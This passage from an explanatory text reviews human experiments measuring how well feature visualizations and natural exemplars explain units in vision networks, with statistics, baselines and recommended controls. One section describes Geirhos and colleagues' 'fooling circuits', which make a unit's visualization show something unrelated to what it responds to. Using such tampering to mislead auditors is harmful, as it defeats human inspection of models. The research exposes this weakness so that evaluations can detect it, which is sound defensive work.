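An accuracy of 80 percent would then mean that participants knew the answer 60 percent of the time, and an accuracy of 60 percent would mean they knew it 20 percent of the time. Real participants often have a hunch that is better than a guess but worse than knowledge, so this is only a rough guide to reading the scores.

### Choosing the images

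Borowski and colleagues chose extreme query images, as different from each other as possible, because they wanted to know how much the reference images could help under the best conditions. If participants had failed even then, the reference images would have been useless for this kind of prediction. Success is harder to interpret, because most photographs activate a channel only moderately. Similarly, someone who has read a food critic's nine warmest and nine harshest reviews could probably tell which of two other restaurants the critic loved and which the critic hated, but would need to understand the critic's taste much better to predict a preference between two ordinary restaurants.

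The number of reference images also matters. In their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed participants either one or nine strongly activating images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones. With only one strongly activating image, participants were right 73 percent of the time if it was a photograph and 64 percent if it was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, these figures rose to 91 and 72 percent. One photograph of a terrier on a lawn is compatible with many hypotheses (fur, grass, ears, the colour brown), and eight more photographs probably help by ruling out most of them.

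A drawback of weakly activating images is that participants can answer correctly without knowing what the channel responds to. A few participants said that if one query clearly belonged with the weakly activating panel, they chose the other. Someone could do this with the fur channel after noticing only that it doesn't respond to bridges.

The experimenter also needs to know how well people do without reference images. Participants may guess that a program prefers a photograph of an animal to one of a blank wall, and they may often be right. In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, accuracy without references was close to 50 percent, so almost any accuracy above that level came from the reference images. The 2021 results show that accuracy without references isn't close to 50 percent in every version of the test.

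Another choice is which channels to test. Published articles tend to display feature visualizations that look good, and a test that used only those might make the method seem better than it is. Borowski and colleagues tested 45 channels in their first experiment. They drew 36 at random from different parts of the network and picked the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the results for synthetic images and natural exemplars (p = 0.035). The published examples may therefore be a little easier than average, but they don't seem to be very unrepresentative.

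To sample units from several networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel first drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer. Later layers usually contain more units than early ones, so drawing units at random from a whole network would mostly test the later layers.

### Choosing the participants

In their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between 10 experts on neural networks and 13 lay participants (p = 0.44), though they had expected the experts to do better. Groups this small could easily hide a modest advantage, but the result makes sense, because the task is to find what several pictures have in common, and knowing how a convolution works doesn't help with that. The result encouraged researchers to recruit participants for the later studies through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

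An experimenter can show every condition to the same people or give each condition to a different group. Borowski and colleagues gave each participant both synthetic images and natural exemplars, so a participant who was unusually good at the task raised both scores, and the comparison between them remained fair. This is why 10 people could be enough for the first experiment. However, earlier trials can affect later ones. A participant who has worked out from photographs that a channel responds to fur may remember this when they see the same channel's synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues therefore varied which kind of image came first and used new query photographs each time.

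Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues gave each crowdworker only one kind of reference image. Someone who invents a new visualization can then test it on a new group and compare the result with the existing data, without repeating the old conditions. But the groups may differ by chance, so this design needs more people per condition. The researchers used 50.

Practice trials make sure participants understand the task before their answers count. The 2021 study gave crowdworkers at most five attempts to get all four trials in a practice block right. Catch trials check that people are still paying attention. Borowski and colleagues made theirs by copying one of the reference images into the pair of queries, so that anyone who looked at the screen could answer. The 10 participants in the first experiment missed 2 of 180 catch trials.

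Checks have to be stricter online, where nobody is watching the participants. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues discarded the data of anyone who failed two of the three catch trials, chose the same side every time, spent less than 20 seconds on the instructions (15 if there were no reference images to explain), or took an implausibly short or long time over the whole experiment. They set these rules before collecting the data, because a researcher who can adjust them later could be tempted to exclude participants with inconvenient results.

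Feedback can help participants too. Borowski and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every trial, and lay participants in particular said this taught them new strategies. Because the main trials within a block concerned different channels, participants could learn from feedback to look at textures as well as objects, but not what the next channel responded to. In the 2021 study, only the practice trials had feedback, so the question participants had to answer isn't the only reason the two studies' accuracies differ.

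Finally, the experimenter has to decide how many units to test and how many answers to collect for each. If the true probability of a correct answer for a unit is $p$, and $n$ people each answer once, the typical error in the unit's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel accepted an error of up to 0.1 and chose 30 answers per unit, which gives an error of at most 0.09. A unit that scores 80 percent could therefore easily have a true value of 70 or 90. Averages over many units vary much less. The researchers judged a difference of 10 percentage points between two networks large enough to matter in practice and calculated that detecting it would take about 86 units per network. They chose 84 so that the trials divided evenly among 63 participants, with 40 trials each.

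### Synthetic images against photographs

In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4 percent of trials with synthetic images and 92 ± 2 percent with natural exemplars (margins are two standard errors). When they were right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster on average with natural exemplars, and said much more often that they were very confident. The advantage held in most layers of the network.

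One condition of the second experiment repeated the original arrangement of nine strong and nine weak references, with 23 new participants and mostly different channels. Accuracy with natural exemplars was 91 percent, almost the same as before, but accuracy with synthetic images was only 72 percent, so the gap nearly doubled. Both experiments support the same ranking of the two methods, but the first experiment's 82 percent accuracy with synthetic images clearly can't be assumed to hold for other samples of channels and people.

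Participants' impressions were more mixed. In a separate task, they used a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how intuitively a channel's synthetic images explained the natural exemplars shown beside them. The average rating was about neutral and individuals disagreed widely, even though all three channels came from a published selection of interpretable ones. In the second experiment, ratings rose significantly from beginning to end for only one of the three channels. Some participants called the synthetic images exhausting, and four said their first gut feeling about them was more reliable than further thought.

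The ranking varied between channels. For one channel, four of the ten participants answered correctly with synthetic images and nine with natural exemplars. For another, the reverse was true. With only ten answers per channel, chance may have exaggerated these differences, but they suggest that it could be a mistake to call a channel interpretable or uninterpretable without saying which images people saw. Among the difficult channels, Borowski and colleagues found reference images that were too varied, features that matched no familiar concept, and features as small as an eye. They were also surprised by how often participants answered correctly when the researchers themselves couldn't see why.

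One could object that the comparison was unfair because the query images were photographs, which are easier to match with other photographs than with the strange textures that optimization produces. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are the relevant test because people want to explain how networks respond to them. They add that supporters of feature visualization had presented its independence from real photographs as an advantage, because it was supposed to isolate exactly what a unit responds to. This is a good answer if the aim is to choose a method for predicting responses to photographs, but it doesn't show that the synthetic images were less faithful to the channel. They may have contained the right information in a form that participants found hard to use.

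The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the natural exemplars did. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization once the activation reached that of the natural exemplars, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognizable content.

### Covering part of the photograph

Natural exemplars may not show whether a channel responds to a dog's eye or to the whole face, because dogs' eyes nearly always appear on dogs' faces. Optimization adds only what raises the activation, so many researchers believed that synthetic images show what *causes* a unit to respond. The original two-choice test can't check this belief, because a participant who thinks the channel responds to dogs will pick the photograph of a dog, whichever part of the dog the channel responds to.

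Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a test that depends on which part of a photograph activates a channel. They took a photograph that strongly activated the channel and covered part of it with a square patch, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. The patch's sides were 40 percent as long as the photograph's, so it covered 16 percent of the area. They calculated the channel's activation for every possible position of the patch and kept the positions that gave the highest and lowest activation. Participants saw both versions and had to choose the one that activated the channel more. For a channel that responds to dogs' eyes, the patch might cover the dog's head in one version and a sofa cushion in the other.

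The study had five conditions: synthetic images, natural exemplars, a mixture of both, natural exemplars with everything blurred except the most important patch, and no reference images. A total of 323 crowdworkers took part, and the two first authors also took the test in every condition.

The crowdworkers were right 67 percent of the time with synthetic images, 66 or 67 percent with the other three kinds of reference image, and 60 percent with no reference images. The only significant differences were between having reference images and having none. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain these results, since the two authors, who knew the task thoroughly, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better.

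These participants had no information about the channel, so their 60 percent accuracy probably came from general knowledge of photographs. Networks trained to name objects tend to respond to objects, so covering the dog is likely to matter more than covering the sofa. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested several rules based on such knowledge. Always choosing the version that left the main object most visible gave 63 percent accuracy, and so did always choosing the version in which the patch hid the more uniform area. People who saw the reference images therefore did only about four points better than rules that ignore the channel.

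This is strong evidence against the claim that feature visualizations are especially good at revealing causes, at least for this method and network. The advantage of natural exemplars disappeared because the question changed, not because the setting did. When the researchers repeated part of the original test online, natural exemplars again did better.

The low scores are weak evidence that people had learned nothing about the channels. Participants did better when the two versions of a photograph differed more in activation, and in some trials the difference was small. The test also covered just 18 channels, and a few of them, including one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, were much easier than the rest. A fixed square is also a crude way to cover a feature. If fur fills most of a photograph, both patches will cover some of it, so a participant who correctly believes that the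 channel responds to fur may still have to guess. Nobody measured how well people would do with a correct description of each channel, so we don't know how far 67 percent is from the best score people could achieve on this test.

### Nine networks and harder questions

By 2023, image-recognition networks had become much larger and more accurate than GoogLeNet, and there were reasons to hope that their units had also become easier to interpret. A network with more units can rely less on single units that respond to several unrelated things, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the original two-choice test to check whether the units had become easier to interpret. Their nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million photographs and others on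 400 million. The study collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks.

The study found no benefit from scale. With natural exemplars, people scored around 80 percent for all the networks, and no newer network did better than GoogLeNet. The most modern designs did slightly worse, but most differences between networks were not significant. More accurate networks did not have clearer units, and with synthetic images the scores even tended to fall as accuracy rose. Within a network, the depth of a layer was usually a poor predictor of how easy its units were to interpret, except in two networks trained on the larger collection, where later layers were easier than early ones.

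Natural exemplars also beat synthetic images for every network on which the researchers tested both. They left synthetic images out for vision transformers, a newer design without the usual channels, because there was no generally accepted way to make them. Earlier researchers had tuned the optimization settings for GoogLeNet, and the same settings could produce poor images for another network and make it look less interpretable than it was. To make the comparison fair, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel wrote a program that chose the settings separately for each unit. It searched for the most varied set of images that still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did.

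The score of 80 percent again came from extreme query images, so the researchers repeated the test for two of the networks with queries from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations, and with weak queries correspondingly closer to the middle. At the 95th percentile, one photograph in twenty activates the unit more strongly than the query, so these are still strong responses. The reference images remained as extreme as before.

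With natural exemplars, accuracy had already dropped markedly at the 99th percentile, and it kept falling at the 95th and 85th. With synthetic images, it was close to chance at the 95th percentile. A unit's score on extreme queries didn't predict how much it would lose on moderate ones, so the easy test didn't show which units people understood best in this wider sense.

The harder test would be unreasonable if a unit had one kind of response to the images that activate it most and another kind to the rest, because the most activating reference images would then be no guide to moderately activating queries. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for this in the distribution of activations. They found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, and concluded that the moderate queries probably belonged to the same kind of response. A smooth distribution makes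 two kinds of response less likely but can't exclude them, since a unit might respond very strongly to fur and fairly strongly to carpets without a visible gap between them.

Some fall in accuracy was also inevitable, because there is less to detect as the two queries get closer in activation. If they activated the unit equally, there would be no right answer. The drop at the 99th percentile is the most informative, because the two queries there are still very far apart in activation. It suggests that people had learned to recognize the inputs that activate a unit most strongly without learning much about how it responds to other inputs.

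Later work has qualified the comparison between networks. These tests were based on the assumption that single units are the right things to look at, but Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, found in an adapted two-choice test that people did better with learned combinations of units. Using these combinations also revealed a difference between two networks that single units had hidden. Raw scores from different networks may not be comparable at all, since Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed that participants can beat chance even with uninformative references, and by more for one network than for another.

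Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released the responses as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), so that others could investigate why some units are easier than others. For each trial, it contains the query and reference images and the participant's choice, confidence rating and response time. They tested two explanations themselves, that people more easily recognize a feature concentrated in one place and that units which respond rarely are clearer, but neither predicted the scores. They also hoped that others would use the data to develop automatic substitutes for human participants. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

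### From recognizing to knowing a unit's role

The questions in these experiments require different amounts of knowledge. Suppose a channel responds to wheels. In the original test, the queries might be photographs of a car and a bowl of soup. A participant who believes that the channel responds to cars will answer correctly, and will keep doing so as long as the strong queries are cars, bicycles and lorries. These correct answers show that the reference images help people recognize photographs that strongly activate the channel, but not that people know what in those photographs activates it.

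Covering part of the image can separate the belief "cars" from the belief "wheels". If one patch hides the wheels and the other hides the windscreen, only "wheels" gives an answer. Success would show that people can predict the effect of at least one kind of intervention. It would show less than success at Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual task, where people have to find the change themselves. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues offered two ready-made changes because this made a large-scale experiment practical.

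Neither task tests whether people know how the network uses the channel. Later layers might use wheels as evidence for "bus", as evidence against "boat", or hardly at all. Reference images show which inputs activate the channel, but not what the rest of the network does with the activation. A person could therefore describe perfectly what activates the channel and still be unable to predict the effect of removing it.

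An experimenter could test this with another two-choice question. The program would set the channel's activation to zero, record how the network's scores for different labels changed, and ask participants which of two labels' scores had fallen more. People who had seen only the reference images would probably guess "bus" over "boat" because buses have wheels, so the test would need some channels whose effects contradict such guesses, as well as a group with no reference images. The experimenter could show another group both the reference images and a diagram of the channel's connections to later layers, to find out whether people learned anything about the channel's role from the diagram that they could not learn from the images.

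## Checking that the score reflects the picture and the model

If participants pick the right photograph in four trials out of five, this suggests that they learned something about the unit from its reference images, but the score alone can't rule out two other explanations. They may have found the answers without learning anything from those images, or they may have learned something that doesn't match what the model does when it processes ordinary photographs.

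### Answering by elimination

People can answer a two-choice trial correctly just by ruling out the query image that resembles the weakly activating references. Colin and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can do this way.

They used two of the nine networks that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested: ResNet-50, a CNN, and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation. These carry little or no information about what activates the unit, so participants who relied on them should have been right half the time. Instead, participants were right in 60.0 percent of trials for ResNet-50 (62 participants, 2,480 trials) and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32 (46 participants, 1,840 trials).

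If people either knew the answer or guessed blindly, they knew it in about 20 percent of the ResNet-50 trials and 7 percent of the ViT-B/32 trials. The effect for ViT-B/32 is small. The 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy runs from 51.3 to 55.9 percent, and may be too narrow because the calculation treats all trials as independent, although each participant answered 40 of them. The evidence for an effect is much stronger for ResNet-50.

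The experiment doesn't prove that all the extra correct answers came from elimination, since some may have come from general guesses about what a program would prefer. Participants who saw no reference images in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment scored close to 50 percent, which suggests that such guesses don't help much in this kind of trial, at least for GoogLeNet. But that control could not have detected elimination, because it also removed the weakly activating images.

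Answering by elimination should count if the aim is only to predict activations, because someone who notices that the dog-fur channel doesn't respond to bridges has learned something true about it. It becomes a problem when the experimenter credits the strongly activating images with the whole score, or concludes that participants know what the unit responds to.

### Correcting for what people can guess

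In the original study, people scored 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's own baseline, which reverses the ranking. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 above its own (they report 27, presumably from unrounded scores).

Subtraction has a drawback, however. A network with a high baseline has less room for improvement: people can gain at most 40 points for ResNet-50 but 46.4 for ViT-B/32. Suppose the strongly activating images give people the answer in a fraction $k$ of trials, and in the rest they do only as well as the baseline $b$. Their accuracy is then

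$$a = k + (1-k)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

For ResNet-50 this is 23/40, or 57.5 percent, and for ViT-B/32 it is 26.4/46.4, or 56.9 percent. Moving each baseline within its confidence interval changes both results by about two points in either direction, far more than the 0.6-point difference between them.

The formula assumes that the strongly activating images are just as likely to help in trials that people could have solved by elimination as in other trials. That may be false. If both strategies work best when the two query images are very different, they will tend to succeed in the same trials. The corrected scores depend heavily on this overlap:

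| Assumed overlap between the two strategies | ResNet-50: trials in which the images would have been enough | ViT-B/32: trials in which the images would have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| The images help in every trial that elimination could solve | 66% | 60% |
| The two strategies succeed independently | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| The two strategies never succeed in the same trial | 46% | 53% |

The top row gives the same ranking as the raw scores, and the bottom row gives the same ranking as subtraction. Colin and colleagues are therefore right that raw scores from different networks can't safely be compared, but their reversed ranking isn't established either. An experimenter could learn more by giving one group the real references and another group the middling ones for the same queries, then checking whether both groups succeed in the same trials.

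### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues stopped offering two options, so that people could not answer by eliminating the wrong one. To measure what they call localizability, they ask people to click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a feature to be active. To measure semanticity, they ask people to describe the feature in their own words.

Colin and colleagues also switched from testing single neurons to testing features learned by a sparse autoencoder. A network may represent more patterns than it has neurons by letting several patterns share the same neurons, so a neuron can respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single pattern. They trained one autoencoder for each model and allowed at most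 38 features to be active for each small patch of an image, out of 7,680 (3,840 for the smallest model). Their earlier experiment, which used a different method of finding such patterns, gave them some reason to expect that people would find these features clearer than neurons.

To compare similar features across models, the researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and found the three features that contributed most to each model's classification of it, which gave 1,677 trials per model. They used many features rather than collecting many answers for each because a pilot with 80 neurons had shown that this gave a steadier average for the whole model. In simulations based on the pilot data, the average from 30 randomly chosen neurons typically varied by 0.014, while the average from all 80 neurons varied by 0.028 if each had only three trials on a single image. This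 approach is sensible for comparing models, but it can't give a precise score for any one feature.

For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine natural exemplars, and nine heatmaps showing where the feature was active in those exemplars. In the clicking test, a heatmap of the new photograph, which participants didn't see, determined their score. Let $p$ be the share of pixels in that heatmap with values no higher than the clicked pixel, and let $p_\mu$ be the corresponding share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

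$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1. Suppose a feature responds to a dog's eye, so that 80 percent of the pixels are below average. A click on a pixel with a higher value than 90 percent of the pixels scores 0.75, and a click on one with a higher value than 60 percent of them scores 0.375. If the feature is more spread out, with half the pixels below average, the same two clicks score 0.9 and 0.6.

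Random clicks don't necessarily give an average score of 0.5, which Colin and colleagues describe as the chance level. If every pixel is equally likely to be clicked and few have identical values, the expected score is $0.75 - p_\mu/2$, which is 0.5 for the spread-out feature but only 0.35 for the dog's eye. People without any information would probably click on the main object instead of at random, and that would earn more points for some models than for others. A better baseline would be the average score of participants who had seen no explanation, the same kind of control that revealed the problem with the two-choice test.

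The descriptions are scored on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description matches the parts of the nine exemplars where the feature is most active, according to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Using only these parts rewards precision, so a description that mentions a stingray's bulging eyes can score higher than one that only says "stingray". Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images from other features averaged 0.19. Agreement is how similar different participants' descriptions of the same feature are.

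### Results for six vision transformers

The study compared six models. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained in the ordinary way to label photographs. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad tasks so that others can adapt them to many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. All four foundation models were about the size of ViT-B. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

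| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability (0 to 1) | 0.803 | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.714 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, so a test that recorded only confidence would have ranked it first, even though it had the lowest localizability and agreement.

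Localizability correlated strongly with the two description scores across the six models, with coefficients above 0.8. Colin and colleagues take this as evidence that they are measuring a stable property of the models, since pointing and writing are such different tasks. This is some of the better evidence that different tests of interpretability can measure the same thing. But the tests weren't fully independent, because participants in both saw the same kinds of pictures, and the same heatmap method determined the correct clicks and the image parts used to score the descriptions.

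The main weakness is that the heatmaps served both as part of the explanation and as the answer key. They came from RISE, a method that estimates which parts of an image matter by hiding random parts and recording how the output changes. If RISE made the same mistake on every image, participants could learn the mistake, repeat it and earn a high score.

Colin and colleagues checked this by scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC. All the scores fell by 0.06 to 0.14. ViT-B stayed first, but SigLIP replaced DINOv2 in last place, and ViT-S dropped below DINOv3 and CLIP. The two rankings correlated at 0.71, which isn't statistically significant with six models (p = 0.11). ViT-B's lead therefore looks fairly secure, but the claim that DINOv2 is the hardest model to localize doesn't. DINOv2's combination of high confidence and low agreement doesn't depend on which heatmaps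 are used for scoring.

The sparse autoencoders also affect what the study measures. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, only about half of the features for CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match, compared with 84 percent for DINOv2. Keeping only the matched features changed no model's localizability by more than 0.033, so the instability probably doesn't explain the main result. The autoencoders captured 90 percent of the variation in SigLIP's activations but only about 71 percent for the two ordinary models. Colin and colleagues note that ViT-S and ViT-B differ in localizability even though their activations were captured equally well. Still, the missing 29 percent might contain the features that people would find hardest.

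Six models are also too few to explain why some score higher. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on three vision tasks, and concluded that the two are largely unrelated. But most of the correlations with image classification and with segmentation (dividing an image into its parts) were moderately or strongly negative, including one of −0.77 (p = 0.07). The study could easily have missed a real trade-off with so few models. Interpretability had its strongest positive correlations with how concentrated a feature's activity is in one part of the image. This makes sense because a small region gives people something definite to look at, but the concentration measure comes from the RISE heatmaps too.

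### Pictures that don't match the unit

Even participants who learn exactly what a picture shows will be wrong about the model if the picture is misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that synthetic images can mislead people completely. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant data. Their formal definition covers the reverse case, where two units have the same picture but behave differently. They built examples of both.

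Their "fooling circuit" makes a unit respond to feathers in photographs while its feature visualization shows a doughnut. It starts with a doughnut unit, with activation $D$, and a feather unit, with activation $F$. A small added classifier outputs $E = 1$ for a photograph and $E = 0$ for the artificial images that occur during feature visualization. For a large constant $k$, two more units calculate

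$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F + kE - k),$$

and the final unit adds them, so $A = B + C$. Let $k$ be 100. For a photograph of a feather with $F = 7$ and $D = 2$, the classifier outputs 1, so $B = 0$, $C = 7$ and the final unit's activation is 7, just like the feather unit's. During feature visualization the classifier outputs 0, so $C = 0$ and the final unit's activation equals $D$. The optimization program therefore draws whatever activates the doughnut unit.

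Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole last layer of GoogLeNet, so that every unit produced another unit's feature visualization. The network's accuracy at labelling photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They could also make a unit's visualization resemble the Mona Lisa.

Their other method needs no classifier. Feature visualizations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added a calculation that contributes nothing while the activation is within the range for photographs and dominates above it. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualizations, although they still responded differently to photographs and the network's accuracy didn't change.

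Some measures of interpretability would miss this kind of tampering. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models described sets of synthetic images for 100 features and rated how clear each set's shared meaning was from 1 to 4. The raters didn't know which method had produced each set. This is a fair test of legibility, but the feather unit's misleading picture could pass it easily, because everyone would agree that it showed a doughnut.

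Comparing the picture with photographs that activate the unit would expose the mismatch. *VITAL* (2025), which introduces another feature visualization method, included such a comparison in a study with 58 participants. The two-choice test would also expose the mismatch, because people who had seen doughnuts would have no reason to choose a photograph of a feather, and their accuracy would probably fall to about 50 percent.

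### Ordinary networks

Few developers are likely to install a fooling circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered GoogLeNet. They reasoned that a good picture of what makes the network output "cat" should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do in the layers leading to that output. For each layer, they calculated how similar the activations were for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and a feature visualization of the same class. They then rescaled the last similarity so that 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes and 1 means as similar as photographs of the same class.

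The result was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a synthetic image of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas did. Two other ways of measuring similarity gave the same pattern, as did comparisons with photographs from two other collections. One of these collections contained only kinds of object unfamiliar to the network, so the synthetic images weren't different merely because they came from outside the training data.

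Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that these synthetic images produce the same output largely through different processing. We wouldn't expect perfect similarity even from a good picture, because photographs of cats also share sofas and lawns, which a picture of only what causes the output should leave out. That could explain a value well below 1, but a value near 0 in layers that respond to parts of objects is harder to explain this way. The test covered only the last layer's units in one network, with ten randomly selected classes. A misleading picture can also pass the test. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass but whose visualization is a realistic picture of cows on grass.

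### Predicting from the extremes

A better optimization program might remove some of these faults, but Geirhos and colleagues proved that no such program can guarantee good predictions for an arbitrary unit. Let $f(x)$ be the unit's activation for an image $x$. They assume a perfect visualization, which gives the viewer the images with the lowest and highest activation, along with their activations $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. The viewer may then use any method to make a prediction $g(x)$ for every other image.

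A viewer who always answers halfway between the two values will never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no method can guarantee anything better. For any unit and any method of prediction, there is another unit $f'$ with the same two images and the same two values for which

$$\max_x |f'(x) - g(x)| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

Seeing the images that minimize and maximize a unit's activation isn't enough to predict its activation for other images. Suppose an image has a single pixel, and the unit's activation is 0 for black and 1 for white. The activation might stay at 0 until the pixel is mid-grey and then rise, or it might reach 1 by mid-grey and stay there. The viewer sees the same black and white images in both cases, but the activation for mid-grey is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so any single prediction must be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of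 them. Similar arguments show that the viewer can't even reliably tell whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The theorem still applies if the viewer knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, or that its activation never falls as the pixels get brighter. Knowing a limit on how quickly the activation can change between similar images may help, if that limit is low enough. A complete guarantee is possible for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input.

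The theorem doesn't contradict the experiments in which people used synthetic images to predict activations and did clearly better than chance. It concerns what a viewer can guarantee for every possible unit and counts the error on the worst image, whereas the experiments measured average success on units from real networks. Similarly, if we know only a city's coldest and hottest days of the year, we can usually guess which of two other days was warmer because we know how seasons work, but the two extremes don't rule out a city where every other day was freezing.

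Participants have similar expectations in the two-choice test. If a unit responds most strongly to terriers, they expect it to respond to other dogs too. Geirhos and colleagues say that people succeed when their way of reading the pictures happens to suit the unit, and that they currently can't know in advance whether it will. The theorem includes a version for trained networks, but that version allows any training data. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training on real photographs tends to produce units that suit people's expectations. The extreme query images also made the task easier.

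The theory suggests that simpler units are easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues found slight support for this in the human scores for 84 GoogLeNet units. They started the optimization from a photograph that already activated the unit strongly and measured how sharply the optimization changed direction between steps. Units with smaller changes at the beginning tended to have higher human scores (a correlation of −0.36). The relationship disappeared when they measured how straight the whole path was, and they call the evidence preliminary.

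They advise using feature visualizations to find hypotheses but not to confirm them, and combining the visualizations with other methods, such as natural exemplars. For example, an outside auditor shouldn't approve a model just because its pictures look harmless.

### Controls to include

No single control detects all these problems, but an experimenter can cover most of them by adding a few conditions:

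- **No picture.** This measures how well people do from the queries alone, and the result can vary greatly even between similar tests. With partly covered photographs, it was 60 percent for Zimmermann and colleagues but 83 percent in a pilot for *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). A visualization could hardly have improved on that, so experimenters should run this control again whenever they change the queries.
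- **An uninformative picture.** People may try harder simply because they have something to study. One experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) therefore gave some participants a heatmap of what stands out in the image itself, regardless of the model. For the two-choice test, middling reference images do the same job and also reveal elimination, provided that the weakly activating images stay on the screen.
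- **A picture from another unit.** This is as detailed and attractive as the real picture but contains the wrong information. If people do equally well with it, the score doesn't depend on what the picture shows about the unit.
- **Harder queries.** When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply. Such queries can also expose a misleading set of natural exemplars. Geirhos and colleagues note that someone could alter a unit so that only its top few percent of photographs show an unrelated pattern. People would still do well if the strongly activating queries came from the same few percent, but not if they came from the rest of the range.
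- **An untrained model.** This shows whether a score depends on anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied it to computed scores for language models and found surprisingly similar results for trained models and models with random parameters. In a later comparison, *SAEBench* (2025), the trained model was only slightly ahead on this kind of score but clearly ahead on most of the others.

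## Timing how long people take

If people reach the same answers about a model with two visualizations but need twice as long with one of them, the quicker one seems clearer. Task time is a measure based on this idea.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, consider comprehensibility too subjective to measure directly, so they infer it from performance. They take quick and correct answers as a sign that the question was easy and the model therefore comprehensible. They also draw on cognitive load theory, which divides the mental effort of a task into effort caused by the difficulty of the subject, effort caused by the way the material presents it, and effort spent organizing the information in the mind. If an experimenter changes only the picture, a difference in answer time should mostly reflect the presentation.

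Organizing information is worth the effort. A participant who looks at the nine photographs for a channel and answers in three seconds may have settled on "dogs", while one who spends 20 seconds may be working out that the channel responds to fur, whether or not there is a dog.

Short times can have other causes too. Participants may hurry to finish, or give up and guess. They may be used to one format, as an accountant is used to tables. The picture may look simpler than what it represents. People can read a t-SNE map with two tidy clusters in a second or two, even if the original data points were almost equally far apart.

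### Studies of readable models

In most of the influential research on task time, researchers timed people working with models or explanations they could read line by line, such as decision trees and lists of if-then rules. These studies didn't use pictures of neural networks.

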